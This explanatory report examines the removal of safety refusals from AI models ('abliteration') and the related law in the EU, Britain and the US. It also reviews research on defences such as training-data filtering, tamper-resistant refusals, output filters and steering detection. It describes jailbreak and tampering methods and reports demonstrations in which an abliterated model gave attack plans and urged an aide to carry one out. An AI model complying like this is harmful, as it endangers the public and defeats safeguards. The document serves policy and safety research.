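Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems whose purpose is to generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers other systems if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and they lack reasonable safeguards against it. Lawmakers named refusal training and output filters among the possible safeguards. Someone who removes the safeguards from an image service and offers it to the public may therefore break the law even if they promote it as a tool for artists. But the ban applies to systems, and it is unclear whether a model file on its own counts as one.

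The original developer isn't responsible if producing the images requires "significant technical modification". That condition made more sense when removing safeguards took an expert. Where a program can remove them automatically, a regulator could argue that the modification is no longer significant and that the developer should have foreseen it. Easier tools could therefore increase the legal duties of companies that had no part in making them.

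When people get round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system. Under the European Union regulation's introductory text, what is reasonable can depend on how the provider released the system, for example as open source. Regulators may therefore expect less of a company that has released the weights.

A hosting platform usually becomes liable only once it knows what it is storing. Under section 72 of Britain's Act, a host is not liable if it didn't know that a file was a child-abuse image generator and removes it promptly on finding out. An ordinary person charged with possessing or supplying one has to prove that they had no cause to suspect what it was. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly protects hosts that act quickly once they know about illegal content. These rules give platforms a strong reason to respond to complaints but a weaker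 one to search for illegal content themselves.

They also have little effect on most abliterated models, because a text model that never refuses isn't illegal content in itself. A platform that receives a complaint about such a model can apply its own rules, but often has no legal duty to remove it.

### Selling access

Abliteration sells access to its modified version of GLM-5.3 from California. If it offers the service in the EU, Article 50 applies, but it probably doesn't become the provider of a new general-purpose model, because removing the refusals took so little computing power. According to Gizmodo, the company says the original model's reasoning and coding abilities "carry over unchanged". That claim would help the company argue that it hadn't significantly changed the model's capabilities, though it would be harder to argue that the risk was unchanged.

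Britain may be stricter. The law firm Clyde & Co reports that the 2026 Act makes it an offence to develop or offer chatbots that generate certain prohibited content. It also lets ministers make regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated material.

The main federal measure in the US is voluntary. It follows the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" of 2 June 2026 (title and date from Mondaq). Developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before its release, and The Next Web reports that they can decline without penalty. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised the details in August but still had not published them in September.

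Trump's AI framework, as people briefed on it described it to Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026), covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. The framework excludes open models and explicitly places no restriction on them after release. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials were considering whether to include them. Including them would probably have little effect on foreign developers. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for open Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

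California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is binding but also covers only developers of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their approach to catastrophic risk. A start-up that removes the refusals from someone else's model hasn't done any training on that scale.

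General law still applies. A company that falsely advertises that its steered chatbot passed a safety test could break the federal ban on deceptive business practices, even if no law required the test. State prosecutors can also investigate after a crime. *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI* (Nickel, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general widened an investigation of OpenAI in April after a deadly shooting at Florida State University. The suspected gunman had allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT. A company that had deliberately removed a model's refusals might find it harder to defend itself in such an investigation.

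### Congress after the demonstrations

At its April demonstration for House members, the counter-terrorism consortium NCITE also gave reporters research in which it had asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on America's 250th anniversary celebrations. The ordinary model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. When NCITE returned on 1 September, a congressional aide got an attack plan from a model and then asked whether to carry it out. The model's answer was "Yes, you should," according to NCITE (2026). NCITE's director, Gina Ligon, said the team was showing its findings to the people who would make the laws.

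Three proposals from the months after the first demonstration concentrate on developers instead of people who remove safeguards:

- **The AI Kill Switch Act** would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to slow or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown to prevent catastrophic harm.
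- **The FRONTIER Act** proposes audits and transparency reports for developers of advanced models, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports.
- **A Senate draft** would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

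A kill switch would do little about modified open models, which run on other people's computers. A power to block releases could do more, since it could stop a dangerous open model from becoming available, but it would be a much heavier restriction, affecting everyone who wanted the model for ordinary work. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described agreement as elusive and President Trump as still opposed to regulation.

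### Whether to ban the removal of safeguards

Laws against harmful acts are usually enforced only after the harm is done, and some attacks are too serious to wait for. Enforcement also depends on finding the offender, and NCITE stresses that police can't trace what someone asks a model running on their own computer. The people who sell or publish modified models are easier to find. Banning the sale and publication of these models would let the authorities act without proving what any customer did, and it would make ready-made copies harder to get.

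A law against removing a model's safeguards would first have to define removal. A ban on any change that weakens refusals would criminalize developers who only wanted tidier output, since even a steering vector meant to produce JSON can weaken them. A ban on deliberate weakening would exclude those developers, but it could still cover a hospital that wants frank answers about overdoses and much of the research that established how refusals work. Exemptions could protect both the hospital and the researchers, but someone would have to decide who qualified.

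A general ban on removing refusals would also let each company decide which refusals are illegal to remove. Chinese developers train their models to avoid questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, and a historian in Berlin who removed that refusal would commit an offence. Lawmakers could avoid this by protecting only refusals of certain dangerous requests, although the simplest methods of removing refusals would remove those too.

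The *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted by Michigan Public, says that features that help medicine or research can also serve harmful ends, and that "distinguishing legitimate from malicious uses can be difficult" once the weights are public. Britain's ban on child-abuse image generators avoids most of this problem because a tool made for that purpose has almost no lawful use, whereas a model that writes exploits has many lawful uses. The British offence is therefore a good precedent for banning a model adapted specifically to run scams, but a poor one for banning every model that doesn't refuse harmful requests.

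Free expression is a further obstacle to banning the removal of a model's refusals. The EU's lawmakers acknowledged that their image ban interferes with free expression and the freedom to do business, but defended it as "closely tailored" to realistic images of identifiable people. A ban on removing refusals of any kind would be much harder to defend as closely tailored. It would face a similar challenge in the US, where courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases.

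A ban on private modification would also be nearly impossible to enforce without searching people's computers. There is a better case for regulating the sale of access to models without refusals. A government could require sellers to verify customers, keep records for a limited time and block a short list of extremely dangerous requests. Security firms could still buy the service, and the historian could still alter a private copy. However, a leak of the records could reveal flaws in every client's systems. Sellers might also move abroad, where the law would not reach them.

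## Whether models and tools can be built to resist misuse

Unlike a national law, a safeguard built into a model is still there when someone downloads the model in another country. But software can enforce only rules about things it can measure. Research focus is the hardest of EasySteer's three principles to build in, because a scientist and a scammer may use the same vector at the same strength. Transparency is easier, since software can record which vector a company used. Compliance falls in between, because a program can block answers about making weapons but can't tell whether a user owns the network they want to test.

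### Controls on hosted steering

A provider of hosted steering can check who its customers are, limit which features they steer and how strongly, filter inputs and outputs, and keep logs. Goodfire's *Our Approach to Safety* describes several of these controls for Ember, a service that launched with two Llama models. The company removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and filtered both requests and answers. Safety researchers could apply for access to study the removed features.

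Korznikov and colleagues used a writing-style feature to get harmful answers from Goodfire's API. Removing features with harmful labels couldn't have prevented this. An output filter could have blocked the answers, so either the filter missed them or it wasn't running on those requests. It is also unclear whether customers can still use Ember. API Evangelist, a site that rates APIs, published a score for Goodfire's API in October 2026, but that doesn't prove the service is running.

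Output filters can help where screening features fails. If a service offers 1,000 features at three strengths each and lets customers combine any two, there are about 4.5 million combinations, and each may behave differently on each harmful request. A filter checks the answer the model has written, so the service doesn't have to predict how each combination will behave.

Filters also miss some harmful answers and block some harmless ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful and the steered model answers 35 of the harmful ones. A filter that catches 95 per cent of harmful answers and blocks 1 per cent of harmless ones would stop about 33 of the 35, but it would also block about 1,000 harmless answers. Security firms and medical services would probably suffer most, because their ordinary work looks like misuse.

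Account checks are of limited use because a provider could vet a developer thoroughly and still serve attackers like those in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, who would be the developer's customers rather than the provider's. Logs of the steering settings are more useful. The provider might notice from them that most blocked answers involve one feature, and then withdraw that feature or lower its maximum strength. But the logs also contain private conversations, which the provider has to protect.

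A provider could also let customers strengthen refusals but not weaken them. Goodfire reports that turning up a refusal feature when the software detects a jailbreak makes the model much more resistant to jailbreaks. Allowing only stronger refusals is a sensible default, but some vectors have the opposite effect to the one their sign suggests, so the provider would still have to test the result.

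A developer can split a model, releasing some layers for customers to run on their own machines and hosting the rest. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct small missing portions. The two parts also have to exchange data throughout each answer, which makes the model slower.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of open models

Once people have a model's complete weights, the only remaining protections are those built into the model, for example by filtering its training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents on topics linked to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on tests of those topics and about as well on general tests.

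The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid those safeguards, but it didn't restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

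In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing power to undo this safeguard would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands, but they expect attackers to struggle to find good training text. They took their own text from a collection of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make. That may well stop an amateur, but one group could gather the text, retrain the model and upload the retrained model for everyone else.

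Experiments by Maiwald and colleagues show that filtering training data gives little protection when the missing data is easy to get. They trained protein sequence models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. As intended, the filtering hurt performance on viral proteins, and it hurt larger models more. But the excluded sequences are in a public database, and fine-tuning the largest model on them, which cost $47 to $79, restored its ability to predict viral sequences.

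Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after a leading method for erasing knowledge from a finished model. Measured by computing power, token filtering had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging because GLM-5.3 is far larger than any model they tested.

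However, slow relearning doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a way to rewrite a model's weights that leaves its answers unchanged but makes it slower to fine-tune. Using this method changed which of two models was slower to retrain, even though no more training data was removed. Some of the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* may therefore come from how the weights are arranged, which an attacker might be able to change.

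A filtered model can also use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' models answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper. Adding a safeguard after training helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. This weakness matters less if users could find and understand the paper themselves.

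Filtering also seems to suit biology better than hacking. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely linked as attacking and defending computers. So the best protection for open models may do little to stop them producing working exploits, the danger with the most evidence. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available, but recommends combining it with others. *DETER* (2026) explores an alternative that uses the dangerous text during training to make the subject harder to learn later.

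### Making refusals harder to remove

Filtering removes knowledge but doesn't protect refusals, so some researchers have tried to make refusals tamper-resistant. Casper and colleagues found that these defences do much worse in outside tests than claimed. Developers often report resistance to thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but the best defences last only several hundred steps when outside researchers attack them.

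In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had added defences. They tried nine kinds of tampering, searched for the most damaging version of each, and excluded versions that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. Harmfulness scores ran from 0 to 1, depending on how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it had already cut the model's knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18. In smaller experiments, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were just as vulnerable.

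Weak tests may explain some of the optimism about defences. In one of Hossain and colleagues' experiments, a defence reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weakened attack. When they used the full attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every defence and model in that experiment.

Most of these attacks retrain the model. Defences have done better against attacks that find the refusal direction and remove it. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, make that direction harder to find by bringing harmful and harmless requests closer together in the model's activations. They measure the separation along the direction as

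d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (s₁² + s₂²)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless requests, and s₁² and s₂² are their variances, which measure how spread out each group is. If the averages are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, then d = 16/2 = 8, and the groups are easy to tell apart. If training moves the averages to 3.2 and 2.8, d falls to 0.08 and the groups almost completely overlap. The training lowers d while teaching the model to go on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. An attacker who compares the two groups should then find a direction whose removal leaves most refusals in place.

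On Qwen2.5-7B, the INSEP defence reduced the average harm score across five attacks from 0.50 to 0.08. Under Weidmann's program, the most effective attack, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.17. Needless refusals rose from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent. A rival defence had a slightly lower harm score, but barely half of its answers addressed the question. Another rival made a small Llama model refuse 86 per cent of harmless requests. INSEP had the best average score for safety and usefulness combined on all eight models, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters.

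These are impressive results against the attacks tested. But Brugere and colleagues didn't test harmful fine-tuning, which did the most damage in *TamperBench*, or an attacker who searches the defended model for a better direction. They also didn't test harmless steering vectors, so the defence may not prevent accidental damage. The defence would still be useful if it forced novices to learn fine-tuning or look for a ready-made copy.

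Some defences try to mislead the attacker. One planted a decoy direction, but according to *Fool's Gold* (2026) it failed 65 per cent of the time once attackers adapted. *Fool's Gold* proposes a defence that assumes attackers will succeed in removing refusal, and changes the content of the model's answers afterwards. This might frustrate a criminal, but it could also give a nurse using a modified model a misleading answer about an overdose.

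### Whether a third party can detect steering

The model's documentation is the easiest evidence about steering to obtain, but it shows only what the company claimed and is often incomplete. Casper and colleagues note that developers often omit how much training data they filtered, and say they knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release.

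A company could record the model, vector, layer and strength it uses and add a digital signature, which proves who issued the record and that nobody has changed it since. To keep the vector private, the company could list only a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the vector does. An auditor who later received the vector could check that it matched the hash. But the company could sign a record of one system and run another. To rule that out, the auditor would need hardware that checks which software is running and signs the result, and would have to trust the hardware's maker.

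Casper and colleagues also review ways to trace a model's ancestry from its weights and to verify how a developer trained it. These methods could help expose a lasting edit to the weights. Ordinary steering doesn't change the weights, so a company could steer a model that passes every such check.

*Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. The best model detected 95.5 per cent of vectors for concepts that weren't in its training, named the concept 71 per cent of the time and raised no false alarms. The worst detected 43 per cent. Detection worked well only for vectors similar to those in the training data. Gemma, one of the seven models, missed nearly all vectors calculated by very different methods and rarely detected weak steering. It also ignored most random vectors, as it had been trained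 to do, even though random vectors can weaken refusals.

Training the models to detect steering didn't help them resist it. When the researchers steered Gemma towards wrong answers, it gave them 14 per cent of the time before the training and 40 per cent after. The training also raised one Qwen model's compliance with harmful requests from 1 per cent to 23 per cent, even without steering. A company could use a detector to monitor its own systems, but outsiders couldn't rely on it, because the company could hide its steering by leaving the detector out or deleting its warnings.

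| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | What the company claimed | Whether the claim is true |
| Signed record | Who issued the record, and that nobody has changed it | Whether the running system matches it |
| Comparison of outputs | That two systems answer differently | Whether steering, training or a hidden instruction is the cause |
| Detector inside the model | That a familiar kind of vector is probably present | Whether there are weak or unfamiliar vectors |

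Of these options, only a signed record confirmed by trusted hardware could show an outsider exactly which vector a company is using, though not what effects the vector has.

### The cost to research and correction

Controls that stop people from removing refusals also obstruct people who study or correct them. If a defence hides the refusal direction, developers can no longer use a vector's overlap with it as a warning sign, even if the vector still weakens refusals. Steering methods that correct needless refusals often start by finding a direction, so the defence could block them too. A hospital that could no longer use these methods might turn to fine-tuning, which costs more and can also weaken safeguards by accident.

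Defences that stop people from removing a model's refusals also hinder safety testers who need to remove them. A developer could give testers an undefended copy, but if it leaked, the defence would be pointless. On a hosted service like Ember, researchers who want to use blocked features have to ask the company whose safeguards they may be criticising.

Filtering training data interferes less with this research because it leaves the refusal direction in place, but it disadvantages people who need the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could tell medical text from other text but were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to make them refuse questions about one but not the other. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give trusted users of a hosted model a database of the missing material. A vaccine researcher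 could then use the database without the provider adding that knowledge to a model that anyone can download.
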